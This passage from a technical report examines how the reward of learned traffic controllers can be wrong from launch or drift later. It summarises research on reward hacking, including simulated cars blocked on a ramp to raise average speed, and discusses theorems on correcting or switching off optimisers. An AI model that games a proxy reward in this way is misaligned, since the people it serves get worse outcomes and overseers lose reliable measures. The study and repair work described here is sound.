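Officials can report their current priorities by answering questions, though the form of the questions matters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, developed a method that lists measurable features of an outcome and invents pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features. A person chooses one outcome from each pair, and the program fits weights to the choices. They tested the method on simulations of pandemic rules, insulin doses and automated cars on a highway. The resulting rewards ranked outcomes more accurately than rewards that a language model wrote directly. Even giving the language model an extremely detailed description of the aim often failed to improve the rewards it wrote.

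A formula or a language model made the choices in those tests, so the tests are no evidence of how well a city council would do. But the method suits a council, because "would you accept ten more vehicle-hours of delay to save seven pedestrian-hours?" is easier to answer than "what is your coefficient?". Nobody can ask the council of ten years ago, and though its former members could answer now, what has happened since would probably influence their answers.

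Small errors in these figures can change part of the diagnosis. If pedestrian waiting under plan A was 22 hours at launch instead of 20, the new priorities alone would have given plan A a score of 184, worse than plan B's 182. The diagnosis would then attribute plan A's falling behind to the new priorities rather than to the combination of changes. The finding of drift would still hold, because plan A's lead at launch would only fall from 15.5 to 14.5.

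### Evidence when the figures are missing

An agency that cannot reconstruct the costs still has four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Suggests original misspecification | Suggests drift |
|---|---|---|
| Date of onset | The harm is as old as the controller | The harm began years later |
| Launch-year logs | The same behaviour did the same harm | The same behaviour did little harm |
| Affected group | It was there at launch in similar numbers | It arrived or grew afterwards |
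| Dated change | Nothing relevant changed before the harm | A new station, law or vehicle fleet came shortly before |

At the invented junction, the controller has run plan A since the first day, so the logs show the same behaviour under either diagnosis, and only the results can distinguish drift from an original misspecification. If the logs show new behaviour, the engineers should ask when somebody last retrained or upgraded the policy.

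The third row is weaker evidence than the others because a group that was there at launch may have waited just as long then, without the group or the responsible agency considering the wait unacceptable. This is why the Minnesota case remains uncertain.

An old harm can look new if nobody measured it earlier. If the city starts counting pedestrians in year eight, the first report of long waits will date from year eight, even if the waits had been long for years. Older data collected for another purpose, such as push-button records or video from a crash investigation, can help show when the problem began. Without such data, the city can't tell whether the long waits began before the first count.

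Slow accumulation causes the opposite problem, a real change with no date. Suppose the three changes at the invented junction happened evenly over the ten years. If $t$ is the fraction of that period that has passed, plan A's advantage is

$$10 + (10 - 6t) - (0.5 + 1.5t)(9 + 5t) = 15.5 - 22t - 7.5t^2$$

The first two terms are the delay and stops that plan B adds, and the product is the value of the pedestrian time it saves. Plan A's advantage reaches zero at $t \approx 0.59$, so it became the wrong plan near the end of year six. Nothing in particular happened that year. Someone looking for an event might blame the roadworks or election closest to that date, or find no event and wrongly conclude that the formula was bad from the start.

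### A more capable policy

An upgrade can also expose a fault that was in the reward from the start. Suppose the agency trains a much larger network on the old reward in year six, and complaints start within a month. The traffic and the city's priorities have not changed, so the fault is an original misspecification. The larger network behaves in a harmful way that the reward formula always favored. Most of the evidence still suggests drift, because the harm is new, does not appear in the old logs and began just after a dated change.

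Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this effect in simulations. They trained policies on faulty rewards, called proxies, and scored the results on a second formula that stood for the designer's true aim. They sorted the faults into three types:

- Misweighting: the proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance.
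- Ontological: the proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as average speed in place of journey time.
- Scope: the proxy measures the right thing in too small an area, as when a city monitors speeds on highways only and congestion moves to local streets.

They built nine proxies in four settings and varied the number of adjustable values in the network by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand:

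| Setting | Fault in the proxy | Type | True results fell? | Abrupt shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces journey time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Covid rules | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
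| Covid rules | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Gives movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Atari game | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin doses | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to worse true results, and in four of these the policy's behaviour changed suddenly once the network passed a certain size. The clearest case is a simulated highway where automated cars join from a ramp and the reward is the average speed of all vehicles. Policies with small networks let the automated cars merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stop them on the ramp. Average speed rises because the cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp, but the average journey gets much longer because the cars on the ramp never leave it.

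Pan and colleagues varied capability in three other ways, each in one setting. Longer training on the Atari proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true score and then lowered it, although a larger network had not lowered it. In the traffic simulation, finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the Covid simulation, more accurate infection data slightly lowered the true reward.

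The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, including some in which the policy did badly, so a positive correlation did not guarantee a good policy. Automatic detection was also unreliable. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%. When the proxy used speed in place of journey time, they scored 53%, 55% and 71%. These scores come from only 10 to 23 policies per task, which one of the three researchers labelled.

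The diagnosis depends on which kind of capability has changed. Network size and training time are not part of the specification, so if a bigger network causes harm on the same specification under launch traffic and launch priorities, the specification was wrong from the start. Engineers can test this by training the new network on launch-year traffic, and they should use their strongest training method in all four rows of the comparison. Calling this an original misspecification seems odd when nobody was harmed before the upgrade, but it correctly directs engineers to the formula rather than the traffic.

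The specification includes what the controller observes and which actions it may take. An agency that installs better cameras, or lets the controller set green times more finely, has therefore launched a new specification, even if the reward stays the same. The four-way comparison should then use the date of that change as the launch date.

Greater capability does not always make the problem worse. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding models' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two, though even the strongest had some gap. All the models did almost equally well on the visible tests, so the difference between them appeared only on the hidden ones. But coding models also get a written description of what their users want, and the stronger models were better at working out the intention behind it. An ordinary signal controller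 receives only the reward, so the 2022 results are probably a better guide to how it will behave.

### Later work in the same traffic simulation

Later researchers reused the merging-car simulation, mostly to look for ways to prevent or repair the fault. They also explained more exactly how a sensible reward fails.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a reward with some familiar behaviour in mind. Among human drivers, higher average speed really does go with shorter journeys, because people hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. They define a proxy $\tilde R$ as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward $R$ in the situations that a familiar base policy encounters:

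$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - \tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R - m}{\sigma}\right] = r > 0$$

Here $\tilde m$ and $m$ are the average rewards under the base policy, and $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ their standard deviations. Reward hacking has occurred if a policy trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. They prevent it by subtracting a penalty that grows as the new policy's situations differ from the base policy's, and the theory calls for a smaller penalty when $r$ is higher. In the traffic simulation, the median true rewards over five training runs were, in thousands:

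| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy, a model of human driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed with the penalty | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

At the best penalty strength, the penalty recovered more than 80% of the possible improvement over human driving. But Laidlaw and colleagues identified that strength using the true reward, which a road agency would not have.

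Their definition suggests another check for an agency. Engineers can use one fixed set of priorities to calculate how well the reward correlates with the city's full costs in launch-year logs and in current ones. If the correlation has fallen while the policy stayed the same, conditions have probably changed. If it holds under the old policy but collapses under a new one, the new policy is probably exploiting a gap between the reward and those costs. A high correlation still doesn't rule out a flaw in the formula, given the results of the 2022 experiments.

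Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that the proxy reward is only roughly right. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, they train a policy to do well under the worst reward that still has a given correlation with the proxy. One version considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known quantities, such as speed, acceleration and the gaps between vehicles. The weights in the worst-case reward show which terms a policy is most likely to exploit, which could help engineers find the faulty part of a formula. This version lost its advantage when the true reward depended on quantities missing from its list, which is the problem with a formula that leaves out pedestrians.

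In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill keep the faulty reward and add a learned correction. A person is meant to compare runs of the policy trained on the faulty reward with runs of a reference policy, but in the experiments a formula made all the comparisons. The correction lowers the reward for behaviour that the faulty reward overrated, and is designed to leave other rewards unchanged. In the traffic simulation this did at least as well as the alternatives, though it never beat all of them by a statistically significant margin. The repaired traffic reward still worked when they trained a policy on it for longer, but the repaired insulin-dosing reward eventually failed.

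The size of the correction in each situation would show where the old formula goes wrong, but not when the error began. None of these studies tests for drift, because the traffic pattern and the true aim stay fixed throughout each experiment, so every fault in them is an original misspecification.

### Would a complete specification have foreseen the change?

One could object that drift is not a separate category. A complete specification would have covered the cars becoming electric, a station opening or a new council caring more about pedestrians. The formula covered none of these, so it was wrong from the start, and the later change only exposed the fault.

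Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) can be used to support either diagnosis, drift or original misspecification. They compare a reward function to a contract. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties did not mean it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that no contract can cover every contingency, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same point about language models.

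The objection is correct if "misspecified" means "wrong in some possible future", but by that definition every reward function is misspecified, and a maintenance engineer would learn nothing from the word. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield separate drafting errors from the incompleteness that remains however good the drafting is. They also describe contracts that people leave incomplete on purpose, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, and they list planned changes to a reward as the AI equivalent.

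The objection is strongest when the change was foreseeable. Suppose the designers knew that a station would open in year two and still omitted pedestrians. If they also recorded that plan A stops being best at 4.4 times the launch count, and scheduled a review for the opening, they left the formula incomplete on purpose and did nothing wrong. If they did neither, their mistake was in how they planned maintenance. The formula ranked the plans correctly for two years, so a pedestrian term would not have changed any decision in that time.

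Electric cars are a less clear case, because the designers could have predicted the direction of the change but not its speed. An energy model in the reward would have postponed the problem, but a simpler formula with a threshold for review may well have been better.

The objection fails when priorities change in a way nobody could have known about. If the designers had foreseen the change and installed the later weights at launch, with 4 for a thousand stops and 2 for a pedestrian-hour, the controller would have been misspecified from the start. Under launch traffic, those weights give plan A a cost of 156 and plan B a cost of 152, so the controller would have run plan B from the first day. By the city's priorities at the time, plan B would have cost 15.5 more than plan A every hour for years.

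Even a complete formula that switches weights at the right moment would need somebody to revise it, because that moment depends on a council vote that has not happened yet. Whoever entered the result would be changing the specification in response to a change in priorities, which is the kind of revision that the idea of drift describes.

Software engineers have long made a similar distinction. The University at Albany's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* separates corrective maintenance, which removes errors, from adaptive maintenance, which modifies a program to meet new circumstances. It puts their shares of maintenance work at 21% and 25%, based on studies from the early 1980s, but questions whether those figures still apply. SWEBOK's *Chapter 5*, part of a guide to software engineering practice, uses the same two categories and describes large software as never complete.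 Engineers find the distinction useful even though a programmer with perfect foresight would never need to adapt a program.

### What the label changes

The new formula is the same under either diagnosis, because it has to suit today's traffic and priorities however the old one went wrong. The diagnosis matters for working out where else to look for problems, how far back the harm goes and who should have prevented it.

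Suppose the city uses the same formula at 40 junctions. If the formula was misspecified at launch because the designers misunderstood what the council wanted, the city needs to check all 40, including those where nothing has changed. If changes in traffic caused the drift, the city can start with the junctions where pedestrian numbers or vehicles have changed most. If the council's priorities changed, the city should again check all 40, because the change affects every junction at once.

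The duration of the harm differs too. If the value was already 3 per pedestrian-hour at launch, plan A was worse than plan B by 7 from the first hour. If the value drifted gradually, plan A was better for almost six years and worse only after that. Anyone calculating the total harm or considering compensation needs to know which of these happened. The launch results are also a more useful standard if the specification drifted, because they then show what the city once found acceptable rather than an early failure.

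Classifying a failure as drift or original misspecification does not settle who is to blame. Blame for an original misspecification depends partly on what the designers could have known at launch. Designers who had no way of counting pedestrians may have launched a misspecified formula in good faith. Blame for drift depends partly on who was responsible for monitoring the formula after launch. An agency whose formula drifted may deserve more criticism than those designers if its own records included the station's opening date and nobody checked them.

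Sometimes the records can't show whether a formula drifted or was misspecified from the start. If a pedestrian-hour could have been worth anything from 1 to 3 at launch, either is possible, and more simulation will not settle it. The agency can still correct the formula for current conditions. It should then check the other junctions as though the fault had been there at launch, because missing an original fault would be the more serious mistake.

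## Changing the reward and putting the new version on the road

Once engineers know a reward no longer suits the city, they can change a weight, add a term, set a hard limit or put a safety guard outside the policy. They then have to deploy the new version without causing a new fault. Evidence on these repairs comes mostly from arithmetic, theory and simulation, while evidence on releases comes mainly from one real learned system, the speed-limit controllers on Interstate 24.

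### Comparing the repairs

Ten years after launch, plan A at the invented junction causes 100 vehicle-hours of delay, 4,000 stops and 30 pedestrian-hours of waiting. Plan B causes 110, 5,000 and 16. The city now counts a thousand stops as 4 and a pedestrian-hour as 2, so plan B is better, but the written reward still counts stops as 10 and leaves out pedestrians. The table gives the penalties under each repair, so lower is better:

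| Repair | Plan A | Plan B | Plan the controller learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 160 | A |
| Cut the stop weight to 4 | 116 | 130 | A |
| Cut the stop weight to 4, add pedestrians at 0.5 | 131 | 138 | A |
| Cut the stop weight to 4, add pedestrians at 2 | 176 | 162 | B |
| Keep the stop weight at 10, add pedestrians at 2 | 200 | 192 | B |
| Keep the old reward, limit pedestrian waiting to 20 hours | Not allowed | 160 | B |

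Correcting the stop weight makes the formula more accurate but doesn't change which plan the controller chooses. With that correction, plan B adds 14 to the weighted total of delay and stops but saves 14 pedestrian-hours, so a pedestrian term changes the choice only if its weight exceeds 1. An agency that added the term at the launch value of 0.5 would pay for retraining and get the same plan.

Keeping the old stop weight also leads to plan B, but the formula is still wrong. Suppose the junction can also run a plan E, with 98 vehicle-hours of delay, 6,500 stops and 17 pedestrian-hours. Plan E puts a smaller total burden on the city than plan B (158 against 162), but the half-repaired reward gives it a larger penalty (197 against 192). Engineers should therefore correct every error they know of, even if one correction fixes the choice they were investigating.

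Changing a weight is the right repair when the reward already contains the quantity and only its importance has changed. This needs no new sensors, but engineers still have to retrain and retest, and the results may not change in proportion to the weight. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a power system, where doubling the reward for power output does not simply double the output.

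Adding a term to the reward makes sense when the reward omits something that has come to matter and that people are willing to trade against other goals. How much work this takes depends on what the controller already observes. Islam and Li could calculate their fairness penalty, the variance in queue length across eight approaches, from data their vehicles already received. Their penalty for collision risk needed a new observation, a score for how many vehicles were about to enter each conflicting path. A pedestrian term at the invented junction would probably need one too, since a policy cannot respond to a crowd it does not observe.

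A hard limit is better when people reject outcomes beyond some point regardless of gains elsewhere, as with Minnesota's four-minute limit on ramp waits. It doesn't require agreement on an exchange rate, and at the junction any limit from 16 to just under 30 pedestrian-hours leads to plan B. But the controller gets no credit for doing better than the limit, and growth can make the limit impossible to meet. If waiting under plan B rises by more than a quarter, both plans exceed a limit of 20 hours, and the specification must define what the controller should do in that case. A limit on each person's wait may remain workable for longer than a limit on total waiting, because the total grows with the number of pedestrians.

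A safety guard suits a rule that must hold even if the policy is faulty, or a change that cannot wait for retraining. For example, a guard could start a crossing phase whenever a pedestrian has waited 90 seconds. But the policy has not learned to plan around this interruption. If it keeps choosing long greens for vehicles, the guard will be controlling the junction for much of the day.

### Preparing for many weightings

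A city that changes its priorities every few years would have to retrain its controller after each change. Multi-objective reinforcement learning avoids some of this retraining by keeping the objectives separate. The reward becomes a list with one number per objective, and training produces policies for many weightings of the objectives instead of one.

Hayes and colleagues object to the usual practice, in which engineers write a formula, watch what the controller does and adjust the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. This tests only a few of the possible formulas, and it leaves engineers to make trade-offs that somebody else, such as a government, should make. Keeping the objectives separate lets a council see the results before it chooses. It would see that plan B saves 14 pedestrian-hours but adds 10 vehicle-hours and 1,000 stops.

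Let $\mathbf V^\pi$ be the list of results that policy $\pi$ produces, with higher numbers better, and $\mathbf w$ the list of weights. A convex coverage set, written $CCS$, is a collection of policies that includes a best one for every possible set of weights:

$$\forall \mathbf{w}\;\; \exists \pi \in CCS\;\; \forall \pi' \in \Pi:\quad \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \ge \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{V}^{\pi'}$$

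Here $\Pi$ is the set of all permitted policies. If the invented junction has only plans A and B and stops count as 4, the city can keep one policy for each plan and switch when the value of a pedestrian-hour passes 1.

Weighted sums can miss a compromise, however. Suppose plan D, with 104 vehicle-hours of delay and 4,300 stops, now causes 25 pedestrian-hours of waiting. At a pedestrian weight of 1, plans A and B both have a penalty of 146 and plan D has 146.2. Plan A is best at lower weights and plan B at higher ones, so no pedestrian weight selects plan D. A limit of 25 pedestrian-hours does select it, because plan A exceeds the limit and plan D has less delay and fewer stops than plan B.

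Hayes and colleagues point out that mixing policies from the coverage set can fill such gaps. If the junction runs plan A for nine hours in every 14 and plan B for the other five, pedestrian waiting also averages 25 hours, and the penalty for delay and stops is 121.0, slightly below plan D's 121.2. But people who cross during plan A's hours still face the long waits, so the mixture is a fair substitute only if the city cares about the average rather than each hour.

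Training can produce either a stock of separate policies or one policy that receives the weights as an input. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two in a simulation where a cart mines two ores and sells them at changing prices while burning fuel. They measured regret, the gap between the best possible result at the current prices and the result the cart achieved. These are the averages over the last 250,000 steps, for versions that all kept a varied memory of past runs:

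| Method | Prices change abruptly every 50,000 steps | Prices change all the time |
|---|---|---|
| One network, trained only for current prices | 0.207 | 0.319 |
| Separate stored networks | 0.063 | 0.709 |
| One network that receives the prices | 0.068 | 0.064 |

The separate networks failed under constant change because none had time to learn accurately. The network that takes the prices as input avoids forgetting because each piece of experience trains it for two sets of prices, the current one and a randomly chosen earlier one. Few councils change their priorities every week, so a road agency could probably use either method.

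*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026) applies the idea to signals that favour buses. Its network predicts a list of future results $\mathbf Q(s,a,\mathbf w)$ for each action $a$ in situation $s$, and the controller takes the action with the highest weighted sum:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$$

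Operators can change $\mathbf w$ while the signal is running, without retraining. Training takes 500,000 steps per junction, as many as Alsaqabi used for a single weighting, though the tasks and algorithms differ too much for a fair comparison of compute. Such a policy can in principle adapt to any weighted sum, even one that changes partway through a run, according to *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026).

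Training may not have covered the weights a council later chooses. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training shortcut that replaces the weights requested in a run with the trade-off the agent achieved. A simulated hopping robot that falls within a few dozen steps achieves only a narrow range of trade-offs, so the network learns from a small cluster of weights instead of the full range. An agency should test a grid of weightings, including extreme ones, before it lets a council choose.

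*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) goes further and says that existing multi-objective methods assume fixed objectives and fail when the weights shift during operation. The cart results contradict this for the weights, but the criticism is right about the list of objectives, because no setting of the weights will reduce night-time noise if noise was never on the list. *BECON* also lets the permitted cost change along with the weights, which would cover a new hard limit, but it keeps the environment fixed. When the traffic changes, the prepared policies can all become outdated at once.

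### What an omitted term can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove how bad an omission can become. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The reward counts only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. If optimisation settles at some state $s^*$, every omitted attribute $k$ is at its lowest possible value $b_k$:

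$$s^*_k = b_k$$

The proof is that if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little, use the freed resources on an attribute that counts and get a higher score. At a junction where crossing time takes green time away from vehicles, this means that pedestrians get only the minimum the specification guarantees them.

A second theorem gives the condition under which optimising any fixed, incomplete reward eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens exactly when, for every level of welfare, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or unwanted.

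The invented junction's formula ranked the plans correctly for years although it was incomplete. This fits the theorem because the controller could do little harm. It had only two plans to choose from, and a minimum green time protected pedestrians. A controller with finer control could do more harm. The theorem describes the result of optimising indefinitely, so it does not show that every incomplete reward is already doing harm.

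One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to hold constant the attributes that the reward omits, so that any gain in a suitably built reward is a real gain. A city could forbid the controller to raise pedestrian waiting above today's level, but it cannot set such a limit on an effect nobody has thought of.

The other remedy is to correct the reward repeatedly. The proof that this works needs several conditions:

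- The optimiser wastes nothing. It lowers an omitted attribute only when that helps one the reward counts.
- The reward counts the attributes that matter most at present. The measure is an attribute's sensitivity, $\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\big/\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}$, the extra welfare $U$ per unit of the limited resource $C$ that it uses.
- The world changes little between reviews. If the optimiser changes it at a speed below $\varepsilon$ and reviews come every $\delta$, the total change stays below $\varepsilon\delta$, and the reward must remain reliable over that distance.
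- People can always replace the reward or switch the system off.

Without the condition on waste, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch the system off immediately. The condition on speed gives a rough review interval. Suppose the junction's formula is reliable until pedestrian waiting has risen 3 hours above its level at the last review, and the controller can raise waiting by at most a quarter of an hour each month. The city has to review the formula at least once a year.

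A real agency would need to review more often than this calculation suggests. In the model, only the optimiser changes the world, and people's aims stay the same. In practice, new stations also change the world, and elections can change the aims. The person revising the reward in the model also knows exactly what people want at each review. The theorem supports regular correction in principle, but an agency can't use it to decide how often to review.

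### Continual learning does not revise the reward

Behdin and colleagues argue against freezing a policy at launch when the system still receives a reward signal and its surroundings are too complex to master in advance. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a frozen policy fails as friction builds up, while one that keeps learning continues to work. The reward stays correct throughout, so the frozen policy fails because it is out of date.

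Behdin and colleagues include new regulations among the evolving goals they describe, and they suggest that a continual learner could adapt to these without retraining from scratch. But somebody would first have to write the new rule into the reward. They limit their argument to cases where the reward signal "can be trusted", which excludes specification drift.

They also answer the objection that a fixed policy is safer because engineers can test it exhaustively. A fixed policy, they reply, either gets worse as the world changes or depends on people to intervene, and both carry risks. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves.

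Another objection is that periodic retraining already counts as adaptation. Behdin and colleagues partly agree, but prefer to let the system decide when and how to update. If the reward may drift, though, it helps to have people choose when to retrain, because each retraining gives them a chance to check the reward formula. Continual learning is most useful where the main danger is a stale policy and somebody checks the reward on a separate schedule.

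### Guards that repair themselves

Safety guards also depend on assumptions. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that rewrites a guard when one of its assumptions fails. The guards, called shields, are built from a formal specification made up of assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the system. Software uses the specification to work out which actions are safe and replaces any other action.

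One of their simulations is a mine with a pump. The pump must run when the water is high, and must stay off when there is methane, because pumping could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the method works through these steps:

1. A monitor detects that the assumption has failed and pauses normal operation.
2. A learning program weakens the assumption until it fits what happened.
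3. Another program checks whether any controller could still meet all the guarantees.
4. If none could, the learning program weakens a guarantee as well. Here the pump must run when the water is high and there is no methane.
5. The software builds a new shield from the repaired specification.

When methane and high water occurred together, the adaptive shield met the repaired guarantees in every evaluation run, while the original shield, which enforced both guarantees, failed in every one. Their average rewards were about the same, at −765 and −747. Georgescu and colleagues also tested the method on an Atari submarine game in which oxygen begins to run out twice as fast. The adaptive shield again succeeded every time and scored 59, compared with 76 for a shield that already contained the right oxygen model.

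A road agency could use this approach for a guard that assumes a crossing always clears within 12 seconds, but not to settle priorities. An engineer supplies the original goals, and the repair can only keep or weaken them, so it cannot add a concern for pedestrians that the specification lacked. Even weakening a goal involves a value judgement that an engineer cannot make by logic alone. In the mine, requiring the pump to stay off only when the water is low would also remove the conflict, but it would risk an explosion instead of a flood.

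The method also needs conditions that software can express as true or false. Georgescu and colleagues warn that repairs may become slow for large specifications.

### Sixty-seven learned controllers on Interstate 24

The learned speed-limit system on Interstate 24 near Nashville has changed many times. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment …*, report that 67 learned controllers have set limits on 17 miles of the freeway since 8 March 2024. Every 30 seconds, each controller chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for the signs on one gantry, a frame over the road. It observes the speed and density of nearby traffic and the limit chosen at the next gantry down the road.

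All 67 share one policy, which the researchers trained in simulation with eight controllers on a seven-mile stretch. The reward has three terms:

$$r = w_a r_a + w_s r_s + w_m r_m$$

The adaptability term $r_a$ penalises a high limit in congested traffic. The safety term $r_s$ encourages limits that step down smoothly before a queue, and the mobility term $r_m$ encourages high limits when traffic allows them.

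The agencies' other requirements stay outside the reward, as fixed rules:

| Rule | Where it comes from | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Limits fall by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next | National manual on traffic signs | Removes forbidden choices before the policy picks |
| Limits stay close to actual speeds | Traffic management centre | Adjusts some choices of 30 and 70 |
| No sign exceeds the maximum for its stretch | Road design, or operators during roadworks | Caps the limit |
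| No single gantry shows more than both its neighbours | Local design requirements | Lowers it to match a neighbour |

The second rule enforces a priority that is not in the reward. The centre wanted limits it could easily explain to drivers, even though this ruled out more unusual ways of breaking up traffic waves. The third rule handles some changes without retraining. Operators can lower the maximum for roadworks, and the guard applies the new maximum at once.

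Over six months and about 34 million decisions, the policy's choice reached the signs unaltered 81% of the time westbound and 87% eastbound. Most of the overrides came from six gantries in each direction with maximum limits below 70 mph. Training had treated all gantries as identical, so the policy repeatedly selected 70 mph there in light traffic and the guard lowered the limit. Excluding those gantries, the figures were 98% in both directions, or 93% and 87% at peak hours.

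The high rate of overrides had a known cause that was present from the first day, though in other cases a high rate can be a warning sign of drift. The guard took less work than a new policy that accounts for each gantry's maximum. Its drawback is that the controller before a capped gantry receives that gantry's uncapped limit.

The guards can also change. In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the fourth rule lowers a gantry's limit to the smaller of its neighbours' limits. In the 2025 paper, the rule uses the larger, so a sequence of 30, 60 and 50 becomes 30, 50 and 50 instead of 30, 30 and 50. If both papers describe the software accurately, the team changed the limits drivers see without changing the reward.

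Developers debug each new version of the system with live data, then run it for about a month in a test environment at Vanderbilt University. Next, the team connects it to the traffic centre's software and checks its responses against a list. The new version controls traffic only after these steps, while a copy at the university helps the team spot problems. By December 2024 the team had put out 16 releases, with changes that included new functions, refinements to the speed-limit algorithm and new data feeds. Zhang and colleagues do not report that any of these releases revised the reward.

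The safety results need careful reading. Zhang and colleagues give a preliminary 26% reduction in the crash rate in their summary, but their own figures, in crashes a month, are less clear:

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits lowered, or would have been | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Limits at their maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both together | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The 26% matches the gap between a 14% fall and a 12% rise, though the paper does not explain the figure. That comparison assumes crashes would otherwise have risen equally in both rows. Traffic grew by 6.6%, which makes some rise plausible. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) summarises the final evaluation, which reports the 14% using the same monthly figures.

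Neither number isolates the effect of the learned controllers, because the "after" year began in June 2023, when a rule-based algorithm was setting the limits. The learned policy took over less than four months before that year ended.

The evaluations also differ on other effects. The final evaluation found a negligible change in average travel times and benefits of almost five times the cost. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee's I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026) reports a separate study of the corridor, which found that crashes fell by 18.1% but the westbound journey lengthened from 26 to 32.5 minutes, with a return of $1.13 per dollar. An agency would have to resolve these differences before it could tell whether the mobility term still had the right weight.

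The Interstate 24 case is therefore evidence that an agency can handle changes through guards and tested releases. Nobody has shown that drift occurred there, which would mean that the reward suited the agency's priorities at launch and later stopped doing so.

### Shadow running, regression tests and rollback

A new version can run in shadow mode, receiving live data and recording its decisions while the old version controls the road. The Interstate 24 policy ran this way from January to March 2024. After the switch, the researchers ran the old rule-based algorithm in shadow mode for comparison. On 15 weekday mornings, the learned policy gave a correct warning of slow traffic 88.6% of the time and the old algorithm 74.4%, and their rates of false warnings were almost equal.

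Shadow running shows whether a new version handles real data, how often it disagrees with the old one and whether it triggers the guards. It cannot show how the new version's decisions would affect traffic, because the old version still controls the signals. If the new policy at the invented junction would have ended a green light ten seconds earlier, the next queue it observes is still the one that formed under the old policy.

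The city therefore needs a simulation and then a limited live trial. Lyft used switchback experiments, which alternate between two policies and compare the results. Plan B should cut pedestrian waiting by 14 hours, seven times the weekly standard deviation at launch, so alternating the policies weekly for a few weeks would probably show the reduction, but not drivers gradually changing their routes.

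Regression tests rerun a fixed set of earlier situations to check that a change has not broken something that worked. For a traffic signal, the situations could include a school's closing time, a failed detector, a quiet night, and every situation that led to an earlier complaint. Tests of fixed rules, such as the minimum green, should stay the same unless the rule has changed.

Performance tests need new pass marks. If engineers required the new version to do at least as well on the old reward, they would reject the correct repair, because that reward favours plan A. They should judge it by the city's current full costs and by agreed limits on how much any one result may worsen, such as 12 extra vehicle-hours of delay.

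The test data should also come from a source other than the controller's own sensors. When Zhang and colleagues checked the Interstate 24 policy against the same roadside radar that feeds it, its warnings seemed to be right 98% of the time. When they used detailed camera data instead, the figure was 88.6%.

Rollback means returning to the previous version if the new one causes problems. The agency has to keep the old policy, its guards and the exact format of its observations, because a policy trained without pedestrian counts may not run on data that include them. Before release, engineers should rehearse the rollback and agree which results would trigger it.

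Going back to the old version is the right response to a software fault or an unexpected queue, but at the invented junction it also brings back plan A, which costs the city 14 more an hour than plan B. A temporary guard on pedestrian waits could limit that harm while engineers fix the new version.

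## Deciding on a revision: review meetings, triggers and legal duties

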